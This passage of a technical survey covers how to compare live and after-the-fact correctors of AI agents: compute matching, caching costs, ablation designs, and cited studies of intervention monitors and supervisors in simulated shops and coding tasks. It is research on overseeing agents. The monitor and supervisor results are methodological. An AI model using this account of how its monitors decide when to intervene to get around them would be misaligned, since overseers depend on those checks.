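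A method's cost in dollars depends on prices that have nothing to do with the method. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had the cheap model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash write three solutions to each of 60 mathematics problems and pick one. It got 52 right at $0.176 per problem. Claude Opus 5.5, answering once, got 57 right at $0.103, so at those prices there was no reason to use DeepSeek. At DeepSeek's off-peak rate, the same result costs $0.088 per problem, which makes it a sensible way to save money.

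### The cost of rereading a transcript

Suppose a run has 60 steps of 240 tokens each, and a live supervisor reads everything so far at every step. It reads 240 tokens at the first check, 480 at the second and 14,400 at the last, which comes to

240 × (1 + 2 + … + 60) = 240 × 1,830 = 439,200 tokens.

A reviewer who checks the run once at the end reads 14,400 tokens. For a run of n steps, the supervisor reads (n + 1)/2 times as much, so the gap widens as runs get longer. Here the supervisor reads 30.5 times as much. An experimenter who counts only generated tokens will miss this difference entirely.

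Only 14,400 of the 439,200 tokens the supervisor reads are new, and the rest are repeated. With prompt caching, a provider stores its calculations for text it has already processed and charges less when a later request begins with the same text. The table uses the price that Yang and colleagues list for Opus 5.5, $4 per million input tokens, and assumes that cached tokens cost a tenth of that.

| When the corrector reads | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
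|---|---|---|---|
| At every step | 439,200 | $1.76 | $0.23 |
| Every 10 steps | 50,400 | $0.20 | $0.07 |
| Once, at the end | 14,400 | $0.06 | $0.06 |

Under this assumption, caching cuts the supervisor's reading bill from 30.5 times the reviewer's to about 4 times, so writing makes up a larger share of the supervisor's total bill. At $20 per million generated tokens, writing a 100-token comment at each check adds $0.12 in total, about a third of the supervisor's bill with caching.

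A late reviewer can use the caching discount too. With or without caching, the money spent on the supervisor's reading would pay for about 30 readings of the finished run. A team could use these to get 30 separate diagnoses and accept the most common one. An experiment that gives the late corrector one reading and the live corrector 60 hasn't matched their compute, even if caching makes their costs similar.

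Cached tokens can make up most of a token budget. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) report an agent session that used 100 million tokens including cached input, but only about 3 million without it. Cached text still requires computation because the model refers back to it for each token it writes. According to *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025), this is why a chain of revisions needs much more computation than independent attempts with the same number of generated tokens.

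### Comparing a method with repeated sampling

Two works from 2024 established the practice of comparing methods at equal cost. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, measured cost in queries, tokens and money, with money given by

cost = α₁ × input tokens + α₂ × output tokens,

where α₁ and α₂ are the provider's prices. They allowed each method up to 20 queries or 10,000 tokens per question. Asking the same question repeatedly and keeping the most common answer often beat more elaborate methods, such as having copies of a model debate or having one model reflect on its mistakes.

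Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, asked how to divide a fixed budget between revisions and independent attempts. Revision suited easier questions, while harder ones needed more independent attempts. Choosing the split according to each question's difficulty outperformed independent sampling with about a quarter of the compute. However, they estimated difficulty from 2,048 sampled answers per question and did not count that compute in the budget.

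Under a shared token cap, one method can still use 3,000 tokens and another 9,000. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, instead compared each method with repeated sampling at the number of tokens the method actually used. The model first wrote 16 independent solutions to each of 150 questions. Mirzaei drew random groups of 1 to 16 solutions from this pool and took the most common answer in each group, which gave a curve of accuracy against generated tokens. Mirzaei then ran each method, counted every token it generated, including critiques and checks, and compared its accuracy with the curve's at the same token count.

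Whether debate between copies of a 3-billion-parameter model appears to help depends on the baseline. On school mathematics, debate scored 86.7 per cent and a single answer scored 83.3, but a debate used 2,681 tokens and a single answer used 295. Repeated sampling with as many tokens as a debate reaches 89.0 per cent. Debate is therefore 3.4 points ahead of a single answer but 2.3 points behind repeated sampling, although the 2.3-point difference could be due to chance.

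Mirzaei made 36 such comparisons, using seven methods, three sizes of model and two mathematics benchmarks. No method was reliably better than sampling, and ten results were reliably worse. In all ten, the model had inspected its own output, either to rewrite an answer or to choose among several. These ten results remain after correcting for multiple tests within each pairing of model and benchmark, but only two remain after a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons. With 150 questions, the experiment could detect differences of about five or six points, so it may have missed smaller benefits.

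In another test, the model wrote eight solutions and then chose one as the best. Mirzaei compared that choice with the most common answer among the same eight, so only the final selection differed.

| Model size | Benchmark | Model chooses | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | School mathematics | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5 billion | Competition mathematics | 46.7% | 58.0% |
| 3 billion | School mathematics | 84.0% | 89.3% |
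| 3 billion | Competition mathematics | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7 billion | School mathematics | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7 billion | Competition mathematics | 71.3% | 72.7% |

At 7 billion parameters, the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The larger model was still usually wrong when it disagreed with the majority, so the gaps seem to have closed because it disagreed less often. The two rewriting methods did not recover in the same way, scoring 3.6 to 10.1 points below sampling with equal compute at this size.

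### Correction that never runs

One of the seven methods, Reflexion, has the model check its own answer and retries only if the check fails. All 300 of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers passed this check, so the loop never triggered. Reflexion appeared to do well because it had in effect become a single answer that used little compute. It scored 3.9 points above sampling on school mathematics, a gap that chance could explain. When Mirzaei forced it to reflect and retry, it scored 5.0 points below sampling on school mathematics and 9.0 points below on competition mathematics.

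Prajapati and Mohite (2026), in *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, found a similar result with a 7-billion-parameter model. Self-correction with a confidence check kept accuracy on programming problems at 95.1 per cent, but only because the check skipped the second call on 163 of 164 problems. An earlier version that always made the second call fixed 4 programs and broke 51. The main cause of the breakage was an instruction to write out the final program every time, since a milder prompt fixed 2 and broke none.

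A timing experiment should report how often each corrector intervened. If a live corrector intervenes in almost no runs, we can learn almost nothing about early correction from its low compute use and unchanged success rate.

### How far the sampling result extends

Mirzaei's models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading ones, and every task was mathematics. Voting works well in mathematics because it is easy to tell whether two answers match. It has no obvious equivalent for summaries, where critique might do better. Voting also requires attempts to be harmless. In a simulated shop, an experimenter could run the refund agent eight times and keep the most common amount, but eight runs in a real shop might refund the customer eight times.

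Counting only generated tokens, on the other hand, probably helped the self-inspecting methods. A model that chooses among eight solutions must reread all of them, while sampling only resends the question. When Mirzaei also counted input tokens for the choosing method, its deficit on school mathematics with the smallest model grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points.

Training can change the result even at the smallest model size. Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *PAG*, used reinforcement learning to teach a model to alternate between solving a problem and checking its solution, revising only when the check finds an error. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B recognised 4.4 per cent of its wrong answers before training and 65.8 per cent after. The low initial rate is consistent with the same model never triggering Reflexion.

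Jiang, Xiong and colleagues then compared K solutions, each followed by one round of self-correction, with 2K independent solutions, taking a majority vote in both cases. Self-correction at K = 8 beat independent sampling at K = 32, a fourfold saving by their count of samples. The saving in tokens could be larger or smaller, because a round of correction includes a written check and sometimes a full revision. The fourfold figure also excludes the compute used for training.

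Snell and colleagues had also trained their model to revise, because prompting alone did not work. These results are compatible with Mirzaei's, since untrained small models waste tokens when they judge themselves, but training can make the same tokens useful. This is another reason to use the same corrector in both arms of a timing experiment.

### Cost-matched results for stronger agents

Liu and colleagues tested four agents, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.8, on 14 open-ended problems such as making a program run faster. Software scored each submission, so the agents could use the feedback to keep improving their work. Each session could use up to 100 million tokens. The baseline was to make independent attempts from scratch and keep the best one.

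They measured progress in Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. This gives independent sampling an exact rate of improvement. If one group has n attempts and another has m, the best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of the n + m, so the odds that it belongs to the first group are n to m. The first group's lead is

400 × log₁₀(n/m),

which means that ten times the compute always adds 400 points.

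Several agents initially improved faster than the sampling rate, so at that stage building on earlier work was worth more than starting again. When Liu and colleagues pooled the problems, all four agents had fallen below that rate by the largest budgets. They then gave another of the agents, Kimi Code, 100 million tokens for a packing puzzle and varied the number of sessions that shared them. Three sessions beat one long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82 per cent of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

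Comparing revision with restarting at a single compute budget would favour revision if the budget were small and restarting if it were large. With newer models, revision may keep its advantage up to larger budgets. Restarting is also an unusually strong baseline here because a program identifies the best attempt without using any of the compute budget. Without such a program, choosing the best attempt becomes the bottleneck, as *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) reports for ten leading models.

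Yang and colleagues tested a setup closer to live correction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash worked on 160 tasks in simulated apps, and in one condition the same model reviewed the run after every two turns and added advice to the history. Reviews reduced the number of completed tasks from 78 to 55 and raised the average cost from $0.020 to $0.030. Matching the budgets could hardly reverse this result, because the reviewed runs did worse despite costing more. But each task had only one attempt per condition, and the study ran Opus 5.5 only without reviews, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

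### Equal budgets after the branch point

When an experimenter branches a run, the branches also need equal budgets from that point on. Suppose the refund agent has a limit of 40 steps and makes its mistake at step 12. If the corrected branch gets a new limit of 40 steps while the placebo replay has only the remaining 28, the correction may seem to help just because the agent had more steps to finish.

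Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed*, compared two ways of correcting mistakes in competition mathematics. After a small model made a mistake, a larger one either continued from the mistake or went back and replaced it. Both branches had the same remaining steps and tokens and the same sampling settings, and the software checked for mismatches. Of 200 mistakes, the larger model could usually recover from 65 by continuing, while 34 had to be replaced. The results for the other 101 were unclear.

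Jiang, Zhang and colleagues used the branch results to decide which parts of each run the small model should learn from. After this training, the model solved 57.8 per cent of a new set of problems, compared with 51.7 per cent for the best alternative. Although the branches were equal, training used about 663,000 tokens from the larger model, three times as many as the alternatives, so the extra computation could explain some of the gain.

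*SWE-Shift* gives each run the same allowance after the correction is delivered, so runs corrected later can last longer in total. If the refund agent always gets 28 steps after its note, a run with the note at step 12 can last 40 steps and one with the note after step 40 can last 68. Comparing runs with equal totals shows what a shop with a fixed budget gains from early correction, including the steps it saves on repairs. Giving runs equal allowances after the note shows whether the agent uses a late note less well even when it has as many steps left. An experimenter can run both versions, and the difference between them shows how much of the benefit of early correction comes from having more steps left.

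### Methods that save money by stopping early

Requiring equal compute can unfairly penalize a method whose main advantage is that it stops early. A live corrector that prevents a wrong refund may leave the agent with nothing more to do. Making the agent use the rest of its budget would then waste tokens and could spoil a correct result, as the forced second call did to 51 programs.

A shared upper limit doesn't force methods to use compute they don't need, but it can hide large differences in how much they use. Yang and colleagues allowed two methods four times the tokens of a single answer. On mathematics, DeepSeek's compute use rose 3.5-fold when it chose among three solutions, but only 1.9-fold when it revised one. Choosing solved 52 problems and revising solved 48, but these scores don't compare the methods at equal compute. Bilal and colleagues tested a method that stops sampling once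 only one answer remains in contention. It used about half the compute of their own method and scored 1.2 to 9.5 points lower at the largest budget. It might still be the better choice for someone with only that much compute available.

The usual response is to report the whole curve of accuracy against compute actually used. The curve then reflects the benefit of stopping early on easy cases, which lowers a method's average compute while its accuracy holds up. Readers can look up each method's accuracy at their own compute budget and see where two curves cross, as the curves for Liu and colleagues' agents did.

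The experimenter could plot a curve for live correction by varying how often the corrector checks, for instance at every step, every ten steps or only before a refund. For late correction, the experimenter could vary the number of reviews of the finished run, for instance one, five or thirty. These curves would take far more compute to produce than Mirzaei's. Every smaller sample can be drawn from a pool of 16 independent solutions without generating more, but a live corrector that checks half as often changes what the agent does next, so each point on its curve needs new runs.

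## Ablations that remove one ingredient at a time

Matching gives both correctors the same amount of an ingredient, such as compute or reasoning, so that differences in it can't affect the comparison. An ablation changes the ingredient to measure what it contributes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines an ablation as removing one component and rerunning the evaluation with everything else fixed.

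Suppose the corrector in the refund case reads the agent's reasoning before it writes its note. The live and held-back arms deliver the same note, so access to the reasoning does not differ between them, but it may still affect the size of the 8-point gap. An experimenter can test this by hiding the reasoning, having the corrector write a new note, and delivering that note early in one arm and late in the other. If success falls from 64 to 57 per cent with early delivery and from 56 to 54 per cent with late delivery (invented figures), the reasoning adds 7 points to early correction and 2 to late correction, and removing it shrinks the timing effect from 8 points to 3.

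### Six arms for the refund case

| Arm | What changes | What a lower success rate would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning shown | The corrector sees the agent's actions and tool results only | The reasoning helps the corrector |
| No draft shown | The corrector sees the customer's request and the shop's documents, but none of the agent's work | Comments on this run help more than general advice |
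| No verifier signal | The corrector does not see the results of automatic checks | The checks reveal errors that it would otherwise miss |
| Uninformative feedback | The agent gets an irrelevant note of the same length and format | The content of the real note helps |
| Random timing | The agent gets the correct note at a random step | The corrector's choice of moment helps |
| Empty interruption | The run pauses at step 12 and resumes without a note | The note does more than the pause |

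The random-timing arm needs as many notes as the real corrector sends, spread over the same range of steps. Otherwise it might do worse only because its notes arrive later on average. An experimenter can match the timing by shuffling delivery steps among the runs, so that a note meant for step 12 arrives at step 30 and a note in another run arrives earlier than planned. This works only for notes that make sense at either step.

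Experimenters can also keep a critique's content and vary its form. *Feedback as an Interface* (2026) describes rewriting critiques of translations in different tones, formats and levels of detail while preserving the score, the main issue and the main recommendation. The least detailed versions are about 45 per cent of the original length.

Experimenters should score all these arms by success, because irrelevant feedback can change an agent's work without improving it. *Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) reports a test of feedback on abstracts that a model had almost stopped changing as it revised them. Targeted feedback moved the text by 0.54 on the study's scale, mismatched feedback by 0.43 and generic feedback by 0.26. Nearly all of the useful change came from the targeted feedback.

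### Showing small models their failed code

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) tested several of these arms on programming models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. İşcan chose 290 cases in which a model had already failed a problem eight times, then gave the model four more attempts in each arm. A case counted as solved if at least one attempt passed both the basic tests and a further hidden set.

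| What the model saw besides the task | Cases solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| Its failed code | 8 |
| Up to six tests that the code had failed | 15 |
| Its failed code and those tests | 26 |
| Its failed code and generic advice | 11 |

The failed code is the draft, and the failed tests are the verifier signal. The generic advice is uninformative feedback with the same number of bullet points as the test results, although its length and vocabulary did not match exactly. When models saw their failed code, they solved 15 more cases with real test results than with generic advice, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). But they did no better with the code and the test results than when they started over.

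The evidence that content matters is fragile. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the comparison between real results and generic advice reversed. A later experiment, *Form, Not Content?* (İşcan, 2026), required feedback to beat a baseline without feedback and then a placebo of the same form. On 40 hard cases, models passed the visible tests in 10 with feedback based on their errors and in 12 with the placebo. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading model would use its own failed code.

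### When one ingredient can replace another

Removing ingredients singly can make two useful ones look worthless. Suppose the refund agent's mistake is visible both in its reasoning and in its search results, with these invented success rates:

| | Search results hidden | Search results shown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning hidden | 50% | 62% |
| Reasoning shown | 63% | 64% |

Starting from the full view, hiding the reasoning costs 2 points and hiding the search results costs 1. An experimenter who stopped there might discard both and lose 14 points. The interaction between them is

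64 − 63 − 62 + 50 = −11,

and its negative sign means that each ingredient helps less when the other is present.

A factorial design tests every combination, so it can detect this. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, used one to study an agent built on GPT-5.2. The agent translated 400 mathematical statements into Lean, a language that a computer can check. It could have feedback from the Lean compiler, tools for looking up definitions, and drafts from a specialised translation model. Without the drafts, the share of faithful translations was:

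| | No search | Search |
|---|---|---|
| No compiler feedback | 19.75% | 33.00% |
| Compiler feedback | 61.25% | 62.00% |

Search adds 13.25 points without compiler feedback and 0.75 with it. Some of the 13.25 points may come from extra steps, because the agent could give only a single answer when it had neither tool but could take up to 24 steps in the other conditions. But when the agent has drafts, and therefore several steps, in every condition, search still adds 11.50 points without compiler feedback and only 1.75 with it. Its average effect over the whole experiment, 6.8 points, understates what search adds without compiler feedback and overstates what it adds with it.

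İşcan's results show the reverse problem. Starting from the arm with both code and test results, removing the code loses 11 cases and removing the test results loses 18, which makes both seem valuable, but removing both loses none. The code arms also included an instruction to write a different solution, so removing the code removed that instruction too. In a follow-up test, the instruction alone made no clear difference.

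With four ingredients, a full factorial design needs 16 cells. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) describes a half-size version with eight, which amounts to testing only the combinations with an even number of ingredients switched on. This design keeps the average effect of each ingredient separate from the interaction of any two, but it merges those interactions in pairs. If the four ingredients were reasoning, drafts, verifier signals and timing, the interaction between timing and reasoning would be inseparable from the one between drafts and verifier signals. The design is therefore poorly suited to a timing experiment, where the interactions with timing are often the main interest.

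Ablations are also weak evidence about which ingredient matters most. In *YouRA* (2026), removing any of four components from a research agent lowered its score over 30 matched comparisons, but the differences between the four drops could all be due to chance. Easy tasks can completely hide a component's contribution. In *AURA* (2026), removing components made no detectable difference on routine actions that almost any version of the system would get right, although on factual questions the full system scored 0.64 and the plain model 0.07.

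### Changing only what a monitor learns to predict

An experimenter can also replace an ingredient instead of removing it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, did this with the training label of a live monitor. Many monitors estimate how likely an agent is to fail and intervene when the risk is high. But an intervention is worthwhile only if it improves the result. For a prefix h and an intervention i, its advantage is

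τᵢ(h) = Qᵢ(h) − Q_continue(h),

where Q is the expected value of what follows, including costs. Two refund runs might each have an 80 per cent chance of failing, but if one agent has already made irreversible payments, a better agent can rescue only the other run.

To measure these values, Zhang, Wan and colleagues restored runs of small agents in ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. From each restored prefix, they tried all three alternatives: letting the agent continue, having an expert planner take over, and stopping the run. Success was worth 1 and failure −1, with small deductions for intervening and for each step. Stopping was worth 0. A monitor's regret is the value of the best alternative minus the value of the one it chose, averaged over prefixes.

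The monitors in the main comparison differed only in the label. They all used the same 26 features of the prefix, the same kind of prediction model and the same two-threshold decision rule, tuned in the same way.

| What the monitor learned to predict | Regret, main test | Regret, mostly mid-run prefixes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent would fail | 0.513 | 0.295 |
| The value of continuing | 0.451 | 0.245 |
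| Whether the intervention would succeed | 0.124 | 0.081 |
| The advantage of intervening over continuing | 0.152 | 0.148 |
| The value of intervening | 0.094 | 0.098 |

Training on the value of intervening rather than on failure cut regret from 0.513 to 0.094, because high-risk prefixes call for different actions. When the failure score was above 0.7, intervening was best for 46 per cent of prefixes and stopping was best for 48 per cent. Making the predicted probabilities more accurate does not help if the prefixes stay in the same order of risk. In one test, recalibration reduced the error of a confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318.

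The advantage label matches the formula but did slightly worse than the value of intervening. The advantage label can favour an expert who will probably fail over an agent who will certainly fail, even when stopping would be better than either.

The result depends on how good the intervention is. When the expert acted for only two or three steps and then the run ended, monitors trained on the value of intervening had higher regret than those trained on failure. However, each of these tests had only six runs.

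Gains were also small on two reasoning benchmarks, where the intervention was to have the same model answer again using a tool. Regret fell by 0.029 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and by 0.019 on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The HotpotQA gain could be due to chance. These tests compared whole monitors, so they do not isolate the label as the ALFWorld test does. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues replaced the second answers with correct ones, the GSM8K gain rose from 0.028 to 0.127 in a similar comparison, but the HotpotQA gain rose only from 0.043 to 0.052. A weak intervention may explain the small gain on GSM8K, while on HotpotQA the failure score may already be nearly sufficient.

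A timing experiment should keep the rule for intervening fixed, because a live corrector that responds to the risk of failure may use its notes on runs that can't be saved and make early feedback look useless.

Few training sets contain outcomes for alternatives that nobody tried. In *Learning When and How to Intervene*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained monitors for programming agents on GPT-5.5's judgments of recorded runs, after human auditors had rejected 25.3 per cent of the proposed interventions. The monitors raised task completion by up to 14 per cent. Such labels can therefore be useful, although they record an opinion about what would have helped rather than a measured difference.

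### Deleting one document from a search

*Bridge Evidence* applies ablation to what an agent reads. It replays the agent's runs with one search result deleted each time, which produced 23,322 scores on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. Each score combines the deletion's effects on the final answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. The paper compares these scores with a static relevance score, which measures how much a document helps a model answer the question when the model reads only that document.

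One question is which political party Hawaii's sixth governor belonged to. An early search result gives her name, Linda Lingle, but not her party. The result doesn't answer the question on its own, but the agent needs the name for its next search.

The two scores were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.026, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 35.7 per cent of the documents helped the agent despite having no static value. The researchers caution that this is not a separate finding, because two unrelated scores with the same distributions would give 35.6 per cent. The static score was also coarse, since only 3.3 per cent of documents improved the lone reader's answer. Replacing it with search-engine scores again gave a correlation near zero, but this check excluded the 59 per cent of observations on which two ranking methods did not clearly agree.

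A more serious weakness is that the design has no placebo replay, in which the model would be rerun with all ten documents. Reruns can differ even at temperature zero, the setting used here. Such random differences would push the correlation towards zero and make some irrelevant documents look helpful, and a larger sample would not remove either problem. Final answers were slightly better on average after a deletion, but without a placebo it is unclear whether the deletion or the rerun was responsible.

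Single deletions also miss substitutes. If two search results both named Lingle, deleting either one might change nothing, and both would look useless.

### Who chooses the moment for a critique

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, present Caddie, a method for training a small critic by rewarding it when an agent succeeds after reading its advice. They define three ways to decide when the critic speaks:

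- windowed, with one critique at a step drawn from a set range, which can be a single fixed step
- random, with the same chance of a critique at every step
- agent-requested, where the agent calls the critic as a tool

In the main test, agents could request up to three critiques. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several searches, the trained critic raised the success rate of the small model Qwen3-4B from 21.6 to 46.9 per cent. With the untrained critic, the rate was only 23.3 per cent under the same rules, so pausing to read a message explains little of the gain.

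Polezhaev and colleagues then held the agent and the trained critic fixed and changed only the rule for when critique occurs. Critique at a fixed step beat agent-requested critique by 1.1 to 6.9 points in four comparisons. They selected these four as examples of fixed steps doing better, so the results don't show that a fixed step usually wins. They left out the random rule, so their comparison can't show whether either rule timed critique better than chance.

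Moving a fixed critique by a single step made a surprisingly large difference:

| Agent | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 22.1% | 17.8% | 30.9% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 36.4% | 35.4% | 41.5% | 36.4% |

These results do not support a simple rule that earlier critique is better. They also do not isolate timing, because the critic wrote a new critique at each step and had read more of the run by step 5 than by step 2. Storing the critique from step 2 and delivering it at step 5 would separate the effect of timing from that of the critique's content. Agent-requested critique also changes the agent's instructions, which describe the critic and encourage its use.

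### Is the ablated input too strange?

An ablation can produce an input unlike anything the model normally receives, such as a transcript with blank spaces where the reasoning used to be. If performance falls, the cause may be the missing reasoning or the unfamiliar blanks. This is less of a problem when the reduced input also occurs in ordinary use. Some monitors read only an agent's actions, so a transcript without reasoning need not be unusual for them if the experimenter also removes the empty headings.

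Researchers usually replace the removed ingredient with something plausible and neutral. Instead of a blank note, the refund agent might receive a message of the same length about the shop's opening hours. Comparing the real note with the neutral one then measures the value of its content, and comparing the neutral note with no note measures the effect of receiving any message. İşcan's models solved 18 more cases when they saw real test results as well as their code. By this measure, the content of the results accounts for 15 of those cases and the presence of a message for 3.

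A substitute can still contain part of what it is meant to remove. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) studies why small agents repeat a tool call that has just failed. One control showed the agent a slight variation on its own failed call, which shared most of the text, so the agent could still copy from it. A substitute's length also matters. When the researchers padded a neutral message to match the length of the real failure message, the estimated effect of the message's meaning fell from 2.84 to 2.43 nats (a logarithmic measure of probability).

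No substitute text is guaranteed to be neutral. "Please continue carefully" might prompt the refund agent to search for the policy again, while a note about opening hours might distract it. Trying several substitutes shows how much the result depends on which one is used. An experimenter can also test the ablated input on cases where the missing ingredient should not matter. If hiding the reasoning makes the corrector worse even at spotting errors that are obvious from the agent's actions, the strange input is probably part of the cause.

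## Direct comparisons of live and after-the-fact correction

Very few experiments compare correcting the same work during a run and after it. Canale and Soulis come closest. They had the same four models try to correct the same 62 failed runs in both ways. Other researchers have compared judges that choose between single actions with judges that choose between finished runs, and one group varied when a model may revise text it is still writing. None of these experiments isolates the effect of timing, but their results help show how large it could be and what else can be mistaken for it.

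### The same failures, live and after the fact

Canale and Soulis used small models as the agents in their simulated shop. They kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three fresh attempts and recovered in no more than one of five placebo replays from its first irreversible action. On average, agents recovered from these failures only 3.5 per cent of the time. The live supervisors also saw 25 successful runs.

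Each corrector could replace one action, and its score is the gain in success over the placebo replay, in percentage points.

| Model | After the fact | Live | Difference (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 | −14.5 (−23 to −5) | 0.002 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 | −4.2 (−14 to +6) | 0.452 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 | −1.6 (−10 to +7) | 0.765 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 | +3.2 (−8 to +14) | 0.609 |

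Only Sol's difference is significant, and it remains so after adjusting for four comparisons (p = 0.010). The other three models did about as well live as after the fact, although the after-the-fact correctors saw the whole run, knew it had failed and could choose any step. The intervals are wide enough to include differences of several points in either direction. Sol's interval also overlaps the others, so the evidence that Sol has a gap is stronger than the evidence that its gap differs from the other models'.

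Each model diagnosed each run only once, which adds noise that the intervals don't include. When Canale and Soulis had Luna diagnose all 62 runs again, its score fell from +37.1 to +33.5. That change is almost as large as the gap between its live and after-the-fact scores. Luna's two scores for the same run differed by 21 points on average.

### Why Sol did worse live

Sol intervened in all 62 failing runs, so it did not overlook any of them for lack of a warning. It also intervened in 3 of the 25 successful runs, with no effect on their success rate. Knowing that a run would fail might still have helped Sol choose a better moment to intervene, because it could have waited for the mistake to appear.

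A smaller budget does not explain the gap either. Averaged over all 87 runs, each of the four models wrote more tokens live than in an after-the-fact diagnosis:

| Model | Tokens per after-the-fact diagnosis | Live tokens per run | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3,491 | 8,640 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 13,332 | 16,480 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42,445 | 59,200 | 1.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4,141 | 19,190 | 4.6 |

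These averages overstate how many tokens the supervisors wrote on failing runs, because a supervisor stops checking once it intervenes but checks a successful run to the end if it never does. If the 22 successful runs in which Sol did not intervene averaged 17 checkpoints, as the full set of runs did, Sol would have written about 5,800 tokens in each run where it intervened. That is still well above 3,491.

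Sol used only about 1,000 reasoning tokens per live check. But in another test, it diagnosed the finished runs at a lower reasoning setting, using 283 reasoning tokens per run, and still scored +40.6, 10 points above its live score.

The limit on where a live supervisor may act also seems to explain little. In 56 of the 62 runs, Sol's after-the-fact diagnosis named a step just before an irreversible action, where a live supervisor could also have acted. Those 56 corrections scored +48.2 on average. If Sol had made the same 56 corrections and gained nothing on the other six runs, its average would have been

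48.2 × 56 / 62 ≈ 43.5,

which is 13 points above its live score. This assumes that Sol would have chosen the same steps if its instructions had mentioned the limit.

The most likely explanation is that Sol used its single intervention badly. In 81 per cent of the failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as an order or a document, instead of correcting the action the agent was about to take. The other four live supervisors, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did this 41 to 48 per cent of the time. Sol also tended to intervene earlier than they did. In 40 per cent of the runs, it intervened before the step it named in its after-the-fact diagnosis.

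In the refund case, Sol might have used its intervention at step 20 to make the agent look up an order again, and the agent could still have gone on to pay €20 six times. A reviewer can see the whole finished run, including all six payments. A live supervisor with one intervention has to decide whether to use it without knowing if a better moment will come.

The choice of which step to correct can greatly affect whether the agent succeeds. In one 44-step run, nine of the 13 models that diagnosed finished runs replaced an e-mail at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one with the original e-mail. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42, and the agent went from three successes in five to none. When Canale and Soulis forced Sol to correct the last step of every finished run, its score dropped from +45.2 to +28.1,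 slightly below its live score. So a poor choice of step can lower Sol's score as much as live supervision did, even when Sol has the whole run and the information that it failed.

Another difference was that the live prompt included a warning that disturbing a successful agent would count against the supervisor, while the after-the-fact prompt included an instruction to identify the decisive mistake. Luna scored 6.5 points lower with a reworded after-the-fact prompt, although chance could explain the drop. Nobody tested other wordings of the live prompt.

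### The arms that ReplayRCA lacks

The 14.5-point gap cannot be a timing effect in the strict sense, because both kinds of correction reach the agent partway through a restored run. The "live" supervisor also read a recorded run, one prefix at a time, in separate calls, so a reviewer given the same prefixes and prompt a week later would be doing the same task. The gap must come from differences in what the correctors saw, what instructions they had, what they could do and how often they looked.

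Several further arms would help to separate these causes:

- an after-the-fact reviewer who can act only before irreversible actions, which Canale and Soulis call the most direct test and leave for future work
- an after-the-fact reviewer who does not know the outcome and also receives the 25 successful runs
- a live supervisor who knows that the run will fail
- a live supervisor who can intervene again if the first correction doesn't work
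- a held-back feedback arm.

The last arm would require changes to the shop itself, because the agents have no tool for cancelling a refund.

The results may not extend to stronger agents. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures. Canale and Soulis tried to collect failures from a better agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash, but 210 first attempts yielded only three tasks that it failed repeatedly. It then recovered on all three in most placebo replays, so none could be used.

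### Choosing single actions or finished runs

A different kind of experiment keeps the judge the same and changes what it judges. In step-by-step selection, the agent proposes several actions at each step, the judge picks one, and only that action takes effect. In whole-run selection, the agent completes the task several times and the judge picks the best result. Whole-run selection happens after the fact, but it discards bad runs instead of repairing them. These experiments therefore show where a judge is most useful, but give little evidence of how well an agent uses feedback.

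Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Editing World Model*, used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge for both methods. It chose either from three actions at each step (step-by-step selection) or from up to three finished runs (whole-run selection). Each cell gives the step-by-step score first, then the whole-run score.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 36.9 / 38.3 | 37.5 / 41.5 | 44.2 / 46.0 |
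| DeepSearchQA (web search) | 63.8 / 68.5 | 69.1 / 72.2 | 72.0 / 74.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 27.7 / 24.7 | 31.5 / 32.6 | 44.9 / 43.8 |
| Doc2Repo (building software) | 33.4 / 27.3 | 42.1 / 32.5 | 43.7 / 43.7 |
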